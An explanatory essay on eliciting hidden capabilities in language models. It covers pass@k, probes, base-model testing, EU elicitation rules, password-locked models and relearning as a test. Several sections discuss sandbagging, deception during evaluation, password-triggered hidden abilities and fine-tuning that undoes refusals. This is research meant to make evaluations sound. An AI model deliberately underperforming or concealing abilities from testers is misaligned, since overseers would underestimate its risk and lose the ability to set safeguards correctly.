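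Harding and Sharadin argue that RLHF leaves most abilities intact but makes the model less likely to try harmful tasks, which would explain why unusual prompts and a little fine-tuning can undo its effects. They admit that a perfect version of RLHF would create Lehrer's problem. If no prompt could get the model to produce hate speech, we would want to say it had lost the ability, even if it would succeed if it tried. One repair is to say that a model has an ability only if there is a reasonable probability that it will try. This works for a model that users can only prompt through a company's interface, but it is less reassuring for one whose parameters anyone can download and fine-tune.

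### Abilities depend on a budget

A claim about what a model can do is therefore incomplete unless it states which prompts, tools and further training the tester may use, and how many samples and tokens. "The model can multiply" might become "the model gets 95% of two-digit products right on the first attempt, with four worked examples, 200 tokens and no calculator". Another tester can check the second claim because it specifies the test conditions and the success rate.

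The token limit alone can greatly change a model's score. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) gave two small Qwen models 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens per answer, the models got 10.5% and 16.2% right on a single attempt. With about 64,000, they got 75.4% and 84.5%. Under the lower limit, most attempts ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, and the marking program counted them as wrong.

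The limit can also distort comparisons. With extended reasoning off and 64 attempts allowed, the models solved 91.7% of the problems in English and 88.3% in Turkish. With extended reasoning on and the same limit of 16,000 tokens, they solved 40.0% in English and 85.0% in Turkish. The models could still do the mathematics in English, but they wrote longer answers to the English problems, and more of those answers hit the limit.

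*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests a rule of thumb that using ten times as much computing power to run a model helps about as much as five times as much pretraining (0.7 of an order of magnitude). It warns against relying on such formulas, because the benefit varies a lot between tasks.

Tools and safeguards are part of the budget too. A tennis player without a racket still has the general ability to serve but can't serve at the moment. Similarly, a model behind a perfect content filter may still be able to write malware, although the product that contains it can't deliver any. Philosophers discuss a fragile glass that would turn to steel just before a hammer struck it, so hitting it would never show that it is fragile. Claude Fable's hidden safeguard had much the same effect on outside testers.

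Harding and Sharadin require only that a model succeed under some set of conditions, however hard those conditions are to find. This is reasonable for a definition, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know whether an amateur could find the right prompt in an afternoon or a team of specialists would need a year.

### From "could output it" to pass@k

A language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability, so defining its capabilities as whatever it could possibly output would make it capable of almost everything. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. The program could output a proof of any theorem that has one, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would produce a particular 20-token proof about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts.

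What matters is the probability of success and the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a p = 0.4% chance of solving the problem on each attempt has about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. For a model with p = 0.0001%, that chance is about 0.03%. Both models can output the answer, but the first needs about 170 attempts for an even chance of doing so, and the second needs nearly 700,000.

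Testers don't know p, so they draw n answers, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and the tester wants pass@4. The eight answers form 70 possible sets of four, and 15 of those sets contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 55/70, or about 79%. The tester averages these estimates over all the problems.

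*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) describes pass@k as a direct test of whether correct reasoning exists anywhere among a model's possible outputs. The researchers stopped at k = 8 to save computing power, which is far too few attempts to support that claim. If a model has a 0.4% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, eight attempts would find a solution only about 3% of the time.

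### The guessing objection

More attempts create a different problem. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right. The chance of at least one correct guess in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 23%. At k = 256, a guesser who can't do any mathematics would therefore be credited with solving almost a quarter of the problems on average.

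Real models should do better than that without solving anything, because they can rule out implausible answers. If a model can narrow the options to 50, guessing among them gives it more than a 99% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) give a real example, a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Given 8,192 attempts at each problem, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got every one right at least once. They point out that pass@k approaches 100% for any p above zero as k grows.

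The objection is much weaker when the answer is long. A model is very unlikely to produce a working 40-line program by guessing, so a single success in 256 attempts is good evidence that it has some relevant skill, unless it memorised the program or the tests are too easy to pass.

#### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to choose better problems. *INFUSER* (2026) left purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons because random guessing among four options reaches 99% in 16 attempts.

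Another approach is to require reliability. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. On five kinds of mathematics problem, the same Qwen model got about 15% of the problems right in at least 20% of its attempts, but only 1% right in at least 80%. They also show that pass@k is an average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, weighted by k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. At k = 256, about 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%, so the score barely measures reliability.

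*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses one success-rate threshold for practical impossibility and a higher one for reliable solving, and treats cases in between as uncertain. Where to set the thresholds depends on how the model will be used. A success rate of 0.4%, or about one correct answer in 256, is useless to a student who can't tell which answer is right, but it may be enough for a hacker whose program can try each one.

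Testers can also check the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that base models often reach correct answers through wrong or incomplete reasoning. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if the answer is correct and another language model approves the steps that led to it.

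This is a sensible idea, but it needs a judge that can detect bad reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues took 720 correct solutions, damaged them in different ways and gave them to three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues used. The table shows how often each judge approved the solutions.

| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
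| One number in the middle changed | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed wherever it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

None of the judges reacted to a wrong number in the middle of the reasoning. The two larger judges were more likely to accept a wrong answer if the same wrong number appeared in the steps, so they seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. The researchers didn't check whether each altered number affected later steps, and some of the edits may have looked like harmless slips. Even so, approval from these judges is poor evidence that a model didn't guess.

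*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) tracks how the chance of a correct answer changes as the reasoning proceeds, and flags attempts in which that chance jumps only late. On the 2025 AIME, this suggested that lucky guesses had greatly inflated pass@k. Harding and Sharadin's test could also help identify lucky guesses. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, the tester can change the numbers and see whether the model solves the new version more often than a guesser would.

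### Facts a model almost never states

Sampling can also miss things that are in the model. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that leave a trace in a model's internal computations but hardly ever appear in its answers. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, on about 1,700 questions. The questions asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which label represents a musician. The answers are hard to guess, unlike a person's profession.

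For each question, the researchers randomly sampled 1,000 answers from the model, included its greedy answer, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. Another language model labeled each answer correct or incorrect. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer got the higher score.

They compared external scores with an internal score. The external scores came from the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer or of calling it correct when asked. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes while it processes a question and a candidate answer. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, each paired with one right and one wrong answer. They removed questions that overlapped with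 the test questions so that the probe couldn't learn the test facts in training.

The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, including that no other wording of the correct answer had appeared. If the model had a 0.4% chance of giving an answer, 1,000 attempts would miss it only about 2% of the time, so most of these answers were probably rarer than that.

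One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" about 1% and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. When the researchers asked it to judge the candidates, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same high score. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second.

Some of the 9% may be luck, since a probe that ranks answers at random will sometimes put the right one first when there are few wrong ones. But the gap across all the questions is too consistent to be luck. The probe also doesn't seem to be merely favouring answers the model is likely to give, because it would then have given low ranks to answers the model never produced.

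#### Does this count as being capable?

By the conditional analysis, Gemma can't reliably answer the question about the bus, because when it tries, it nearly always answers BMW. The probe shows something closer to recognition, as when a person can't recall a name but can pick it out of a list. Gemma and the probe together can pick out the right answer if someone else includes it among the options.

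That condition is hard to meet. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the missing correct answers, it rose to 32.0%. Listing bus manufacturers is fairly easy, but listing everyone a person might have married is impractical because there are about eight billion candidates.

The Codex definition is broader because it allows a little fine-tuning. To apply it, we could fine-tune Gemma on questions about authors and record labels, then ask about the bus again. If the answer changed to "Volvo Buses", the model must have had the fact already, since it couldn't have learned who makes buses from the new examples. If the answer was still "BMW", the knowledge might be useful only to someone who already had the right answer on a list.

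## Why a base model is hard to test

A base model often doesn't answer the question it is given, so it can score far below its ability. Unlike a sandbagging model, it isn't underperforming on purpose. This also differs from Gemma's error in naming BMW as the maker of a Volvo bus, where Gemma answered the question but got the fact wrong.

### Prompts that don't look like requests

In the simplest case, the model continues the worksheet instead of answering, and few-shot examples usually fix this. A tester can also end the prompt with "17 × 24 =", so that almost anything the model adds is an attempt at the answer.

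Examples can show the model a method as well as the format. If they split 12 × 11 into 12 × 10 and 12 × 1, the model may copy a method it wouldn't otherwise have used. Giving only the answers avoids this. Wrong answers in the right format would better separate the effect of showing the format from the effect of showing how to solve the problem, but a base model may then continue with more wrong answers.

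The best format also depends on what the model saw in training. In 2024 the blogger Dynomight noticed that most language models were terrible at chess, but that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues text instead of chatting, was much better. In *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, Willison (2024) reports Dynomight's main explanation, that turning the game into a conversation makes the moves much worse. People usually record chess games as lists of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and a completion model only has to extend the list. The models also differed in their training, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

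### Imitating a weaker author

A base model may recognise a question and still answer it badly, because the text so far suggests an author who would answer it badly. We can write an ideal prediction as an average over possible authors:

P(next move | text) = Σ P(author | text) × P(next move | author, text)

Suppose strong players find the best move in a position 90% of the time and weak players find it 30% of the time. If the game so far makes it 80% likely that the player is weak, the model should give the best move a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 42%. If the player is 95% likely to be strong, it should give that move 87%. The model has the same knowledge of chess in both cases. It needn't calculate this sum explicitly, but pretraining rewards predictions that come close to it.

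Evidence of weakness builds up quickly. If weak players make a certain kind of blunder six times as often as strong ones, two such blunders shift the odds that a player is weak from even to 36 to 1. The model's own output also becomes part of the text it continues, so one unlucky token early in an answer can make later mistakes more likely. Codex's tendency to write worse code after buggy examples fits this pattern.

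The natural remedy is a prompt that implies a skilled author. For chess, that could be a header with the names and ratings of two grandmasters, and for mathematics, the opening of a solution in a good textbook. But a label helps only to the extent that it accompanied skilled work in the training text. People who call their own proofs brilliant aren't usually the best mathematicians, so a prompt full of praise could even lower the score. If a better label doesn't raise the score, the model may lack the ability, or the rest of the prompt may outweigh the label.

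### The chess experiment

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) avoided the problem of labels by directly changing a model's internal estimate of skill. Chess suits this experiment because strength of play is easy to measure and online games come with the players' Elo ratings, which estimate their skill.

Karvonen trained two small language models, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and one with 16 layers and 50 million. They started from random parameters and learned to predict the next character in records of 16 million chess games from the website Lichess. Nobody gave them the rules, but more than 99% of their moves were legal. In a sample of 100 games, every game differed from all those in the training data by the tenth turn, so the models weren't reciting games they had seen.

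Karvonen then trained probes, like those Gekhman and colleagues used for facts, to read the models' internal numbers. For the larger model, one set of probes identified what stood on each square with 99.6% accuracy. Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, while the same kind of probe got 69.3% on a model with random parameters. The models' input included moves but no ratings, so they must have picked up signs of skill from the play itself. That makes sense, because a player's skill helps to predict their next move.

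A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. To test that, Karvonen averaged the internal numbers over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, then subtracted the second average from the first. The result, v, is a list of 512 numbers that points from weak play towards strong play. During a game, Karvonen changed the model's internal state x at several layers to

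x′ = x + αv

A positive α raises the estimate of skill and a negative α lowers it. If α is too large, the model produces illegal moves and random characters, so Karvonen used values that kept over 98% of moves legal.

The models played 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish, a powerful chess program, at its weakest setting, which has a rating of about 1300. Some games began normally and others began with 20 random moves. The table shows the win rates, with a draw counted as half a win.

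| Model and start | No change | Estimate raised | Estimate lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Raising the estimate helped only a little in normal games. The average player in the training data was rated 1690, which Karvonen thinks is higher than the models can reach, so they may already have been playing about as well as they could.

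Good players don't open with random moves, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random starts as low-skill. The larger model won only 16.7% of its games from these starts. Raising the skill estimate multiplied that win rate by 2.6, recovering about half of what the model had lost compared with normal games.

Most of the skill behind the improvement must have been in the model already. Karvonen added the same vector of 512 numbers in every position, so it can't have contained the right move for any particular one. Under the Codex definition, this kind of model surgery counts as evidence of capability. The losses in the last column are less informative, because there are many ways to make a model play worse.

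The other half of the gap is harder to explain. Random moves should hurt both sides about equally on average, so bad positions alone wouldn't push the win rate so far below 50%. But the positions are also unlike most in the training games, and the models may really be worse at playing them. A different intervention might also have recovered more, because Karvonen didn't search exhaustively for the best settings.

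Larger language models may also imitate weak authors, but this is much harder to correct. Karvonen had thousands of games with each player's rating. To build a similar vector for virology, a tester would need a lot of text by good and bad virologists, and would have to make sure the vector captured their competence rather than, say, their writing style.

### Losing track of a long task

A multiplication question needs one short answer, but repairing a broken web server may take a hundred steps. At each step, the model has to write a command in the right format, read the result and choose what to do next. A program called scaffolding runs the commands and returns the results, and the model and scaffolding together make up an agent. A base model can make the mistake of inventing the result of its own command, because logs on the internet usually show the command and the result together.

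A model could handle nearly every step and still fail almost all long tasks, because small lapses add up. If it stays on task with a probability of 99% at each step, it gets through 100 steps 37% of the time. At 95% per step, it does so only 0.6% of the time.

Worked examples help less with long tasks than with short questions, because a full demonstration of a long task takes up a lot of the prompt. Light fine-tuning is a better remedy. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recommends at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent when testing for dangerous abilities. It also recommends giving the model a command line, room to reason and a way to manage tasks that exceed its context length, the amount of text it can process at once. METR described its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

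Fine-tuning examples needn't resemble the test. In the study where Llama-2-7B was tuned on responses without instructions, another copy was tuned only to write poems from their titles. It won 23.7% of comparisons with a conventionally tuned version, about ten times the untuned base model's share. The poems, like the history questions in the multiplication example, can't have taught the model much about other subjects.

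A failure after light fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the training may have been too short or of the wrong kind.

#### What METR found with GPT-4

METR (2024) compared the GPT-4 base model with versions that OpenAI had post-trained. The test set had 195 fairly easy agent tasks, including programming problems, server repairs and research questions. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, which was enough for success rates to level off. The base model also got a demonstration of how an agent behaves.

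| Model and scaffolding | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base, simple scaffolding and a demonstration | 5 ± 2% |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, simple scaffolding | 30 ± 6% |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, METR's best scaffolding | 38 ± 6% |

OpenAI's post-training made about as much difference as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR also added tools, better prompts and a reward model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes added only another eight percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant.

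METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and thinks better ones would probably narrow the gap. It also chose some groups of tasks because an agent built on a later GPT-4 model could complete at least one of them, which may have made the differences between agents look larger. The 5% is therefore a poor estimate of the base model's limits, and some of the improvement may have come from teaching the model new abilities rather than eliciting ones it already had.

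### Whether to test base models as well

In 2024 Google DeepMind was testing models for dangerous capabilities after RLHF or similar training. Some people interested in AI safety wanted it to test the base models too, because they worried that this training can stop a model from showing an ability without removing it.

If trainers reward a chess program for giving them a hard game but penalise it whenever it wins, it will learn to lose narrowly, and its rating will fall well below its real strength. It still needs to be good at chess, because keeping games close against players of every level requires evaluating how strong different moves are. Testing the program before this training might reveal strength that a later test would miss.

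Developers usually reward abilities such as writing software and completing long tasks, because they want to sell models that have them. The worry that training hides a model's abilities makes more sense for subjects such as biological weapons, where developers train models to refuse. Even there, a little fine-tuning would probably undo the refusals. METR's results also show a practical problem with testing base models, which do so badly on long tasks that we can learn very little from a low score.

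Some abilities are harder to test in a base model than others. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about as well on exams before RLHF as after it, on average, and its score on a calculus exam was nine percentage points higher before. Exam questions are short and their format is common in training data, so a base model's answers can reflect most of its knowledge. Testing a base model for knowledge of pathogens therefore seems worthwhile, but testing whether it can run a cyberattack from start to finish probably isn't, unless someone fine-tunes it first. A high score on either test would still be useful, because it would show that the model has the ability.

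The chess program may also have become stronger while it was learning to lose, and testing the original model would miss any strength gained that way. This problem grows as developers do more post-training, because the base model lacks the capabilities that post-training adds. Bengio and colleagues report that capability improvements increasingly come from methods that developers apply after the initial training.

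Another reason to spend time with base models is that they may show abilities nobody thought to test. A few people who used GPT-4's base model for writing reported that it identified them from their drafts. A chat model that avoids speculation might never make such a guess unprompted. These reports are only anecdotes, but open-ended use of a base model could suggest what to test next.

### Helpful-only models

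Many people who disagree about base models accept testing a helpful-only model instead, which is trained to follow instructions and do as well as it can, without being trained to refuse. Anthropic tested a helpful-only variant of Claude Mythos Preview. Such a model can use tools and keep working on a long task, which a base model can't do reliably, and it doesn't refuse questions about pathogens.

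A helpful-only model can still underperform. Its developer may have trained it on ordinary requests and put little work into dangerous tasks, so it could be good at programming but mediocre at hacking. It also differs from the public model, because the two have had different post-training. Outside testers usually can't make their own unless the developer releases the parameters. Creating a capable model that refuses nothing is also risky, because someone could steal it.

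To get closer to the worst case, a developer could fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. This makes it harder to tell whether the model already had the skill or learned it from the fine-tuning, but that may not matter much for a release decision. If criminals can download a model and fine-tune it on malware, the developer needs to know how dangerous it would be afterward, wherever the skill came from. It makes sense to limit the fine-tuning to the data, money and expertise that such people could plausibly have.

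### Current practice and the EU's rules

According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frontier AI safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how companies plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Many set capability thresholds, which trigger stricter safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of skill in, say, biology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that such assessments need proper elicitation to produce valid findings. If a test makes a model look less capable than it is, the model may cross a threshold without triggering the safeguards.

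Developers try to raise scores in several ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists helpful-only versions, access to tools and small changes to a model's parameters or internal activity. The last resembles what Karvonen did. OpenAI took another approach and tested GPT-5.6 at the highest reasoning setting.

In the European Union, the amount of effort is partly a legal matter. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers the most capable models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, the chairs who drafted the chapter said they had assumed it would apply to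 only about 5 to 15 companies.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must comply with the Act but that the Code is voluntary. They can follow the Code or show in some other way that they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect for new models on 2 August 2025. The Commission could enforce them a year later, with powers to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall.

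Appendix 3.2 of the Code deals with elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises what it asks of companies that sign:

- They must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test.
- Their methods must match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and the way they expect people to use it.

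The examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, tools, scaffolding and changes to the computing power a model can use while answering. The second requirement is especially useful because it accounts for the attacker's skill and effort, which Harding and Sharadin's definition leaves out. Asking a few plain questions in a chat window isn't an adequate test if the likely attacker is a skilled team with its own software. Still, "state-of-the-art" doesn't specify a number of attempts or training examples, so two companies could reasonably disagree about how much work it requires.

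The institute compared the requirement with what eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had reported about their models. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noted that hacking tests had flexible token limits and that results for some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons came from five attempts per problem. Five attempts would usually miss rare successes that an attacker could find with hundreds of tries.

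The *Singapore Consensus* concludes that current tests aren't good enough to rule out a harmful capability. The worst behaviour testers find is normally only a lower bound on what a model could do. Bengio and colleagues give a similar warning about red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A red team that finds nothing may have had too little time or access. Testers can't measure how much they missed in an ordinary model, because nobody has a complete list of what it can do.

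## Experiments on models whose hidden abilities are known

To test an elicitation method, researchers build a model whose abilities they already know. They can give a model an ability that it shows only under a secret condition, or use further training to override an ability it learned earlier. They can also leave a subject out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. This last model serves as a control, because any method that produces the ability in it must be teaching that ability.

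### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities behind a password in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. Suppose a strong model answers 408 to 17 × 24 and a weak model answers 398. The researchers fine-tune the strong model to answer 408 when the prompt contains the password and 398 when it doesn't. After training on many such examples, the model performs well with the password and badly without it. The password contains no information about multiplication, so a good score with it shows that the model has the ability. The tester then tries to reach that score without the password.

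Greenblatt and colleagues credit a model with a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself, so it can ask the model to translate like a professional but can't include a French dictionary.

They locked models with about 7 billion parameters so that the models imitated weaker ones from the Pythia family unless given the password. The tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining bugs, and answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects.

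#### How many demonstrations it takes

On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full solution is more informative and harder to memorise than the answer to a multiple-choice question. A choice among four letters conveys at most two bits, but a working program shows the model much more about what the tester wants.

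The demonstrations have to be good. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often scored far below their results with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they were trained on. Developers can easily face the same problem, because the best available demonstrations may come from an older model. For example, when Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

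#### How far the unlocking spreads

Demonstrations of one kind of problem also unlocked others. A model locked on both mathematics and programming recovered on both after training on just one. This often worked even when each subject had its own password. Solutions to algebra problems can't teach a model much about Python, so recovery across subjects is good evidence that the training elicited abilities the model already had.

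The spread had limits. On MMLU it varied by subject, and demonstrations from a subject outside the original locking data weren't very effective.

#### When reinforcement learning fails

Greenblatt and colleagues tried several forms of reinforcement learning for cases where a tester can recognise a correct answer but can't write one. In one form, they had the locked model write 640 answers, fine-tuned it on the best 64, and repeated the cycle up to 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and bug explanations, provided the weak behaviour was right often enough.

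It did much worse on mathematics, because the model was imitating Pythia-1B, which rarely solves a competition problem. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 640 attempts give about 32 correct answers to learn from. If each has a 0.01% chance, the chance of getting even one correct answer is about 6%. A model locked into producing random tokens made no progress.

All these models had the ability, because the researchers had put it there. So when reinforcement learning fails to raise an ordinary model's score, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, especially if the score started near zero.

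### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) made password-locked models harder to unlock by adding circuit-breaking, which trains a model's internal activity, as well as its output, to differ when the password is missing. It then compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering as ways to bring out the hidden abilities. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal state, as Karvonen did with the chess models.

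On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the real ability of both the ordinary locked models and the circuit-broken ones, but steering failed. On programming, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Combining methods helped, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the necessary access. Steering had worked well in chess but failed here, so little can be concluded from any one method.

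Researchers have since improved the methods that work on a model's internals. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) needed only about 40 pairs of recordings of a model's internal activity, one from honest behaviour and one from underperformance. For the password-locked models, the honest recordings came from runs with the password, but a tester who has the password can simply type it to unlock the ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) avoided this problem by supplying the first words of the model's response, which partly restored the ability, and using the resulting activity as a stand-in for honest behaviour.

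Locked models may also learn to respond to anything that looks like a password, not only to the correct one. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), researchers computed internal states from a password, stored them, and inserted them into locked models. States from a wrong password in the same format, ending in 0000 instead of 7731, restored the ability as fully as states from the right one. Leaving out the vertical bars around the correct password reduced the recovery to between 60% and 70%.

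### Whether these locks are too easy to open

One objection is that fine-tuning created the lock, so it's no surprise that fine-tuning removes it. An ability hidden since pretraining might be much harder to bring out.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with tiny models of 18 million parameters, which learned to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers. Without the password, half of the 32 functions were supposed to leave the numbers unchanged. One group of models learned the functions first and got the lock afterward through fine-tuning, while the other had the lock from the first step of training. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but still only a small number.

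The objection is therefore partly right, at least for toy models, though a factor of four wouldn't matter much to someone who can write four demonstrations as easily as one. This experiment also leaves another difference in place. In the main experiments, the researchers specifically trained the strong behaviour before hiding it, which may have made it unusually easy to find. A base model that imitates a weak author hasn't been specifically trained in the skill it isn't showing.

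### Abilities that later training has overridden

The objection draws on *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a study of what fine-tuning does inside small models with known skills. In the main example, a model learned in pretraining to count particular letters in a string, mostly the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, using strings that always had one more b than a.

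A model can do this without learning to count b's, by counting the a's as before and adding one. Given a string with three a's and seven b's, it would answer four. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper, meaning a small change on top of an ability that is still there.

After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, which changes the parameters only slightly at each step, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's old ability to count a's and damaged the new skill. Removing so few neurons is very unlikely to have taught the model to count. Probes could also still read the number of a's from the model's internal activity.

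Finally, they trained the models on the original task again. The models were counting a's well again after 100 to 1,000 training steps if pretraining had included many examples of counting b's, and after about 3,000 if it had included hardly any. A comparison model that had to learn the task from scratch needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 is fairly small, and higher learning rates also changed more of the original computation, so strong enough fine-tuning can evidently do more than add a thin wrapper.

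#### Stories without twists

A second experiment used models that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. As a control, they used a model that had seen no stories with twists in pretraining. Two of the six fine-tuned versions started level with the control:

| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
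|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

An ordinary test before retraining couldn't have distinguished the models that had lost the habit of writing twists from the one that had never learned it. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories, so the gaps at 30 steps could easily be due to chance. The prediction error is more convincing because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

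### Abilities that were never there

This kind of control is expensive for a larger model because it requires pretraining the model from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. In the strictest version, they removed every document that contained at least two words from a list related to dangerous biology, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They repeated a little of the remaining text to keep the amount of training the same.

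The researchers tested the models with biology questions that stand in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The original multiple-choice test was a poor measure of knowledge because always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and also used a version in which the model never saw the options together.

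For comparison, the researchers applied circuit-breaking to a model trained on unfiltered data to suppress its knowledge of biology. Filtering and circuit-breaking lowered the biology scores by similar amounts. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken model's score rose quickly, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. General encyclopedia text is unlikely to have taught the circuit-broken model the missing biology, so the knowledge probably survived the suppression. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the same contrast: harmless fine-tuning tends to bring back content that a developer has tried to make a model forget, but ideally doesn't do so in a model retrained without that content.

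The filtered models also resisted direct training on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the models that had suppression applied after training.

However, the filtered models could answer many of the questions if the prompt included a passage with the answer. They lacked the facts but could still understand and use a scientific abstract. By Greenblatt and colleagues' rule, such a prompt is like the French dictionary, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model already had the knowledge. The distinction may not matter to a user who can find such passages with a search engine.

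#### How absent is absent?

Filtering a subject out of training data can miss some of it. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases scattered through the English documents OpenAI trained it on. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

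To predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with token filtering, an unfiltered model would need only about 1/7000 as much computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30, so the model must have learned a lot of medicine from the documents that were left in. After token filtering, the largest model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

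### Relearning speed as a test

These experiments suggest a general test for hidden abilities, which is to train the model on the missing skill and measure how quickly the skill returns. Psychologists have used the same idea since the 1880s, when Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how much time he saved when relearning lists of syllables he could no longer recite.

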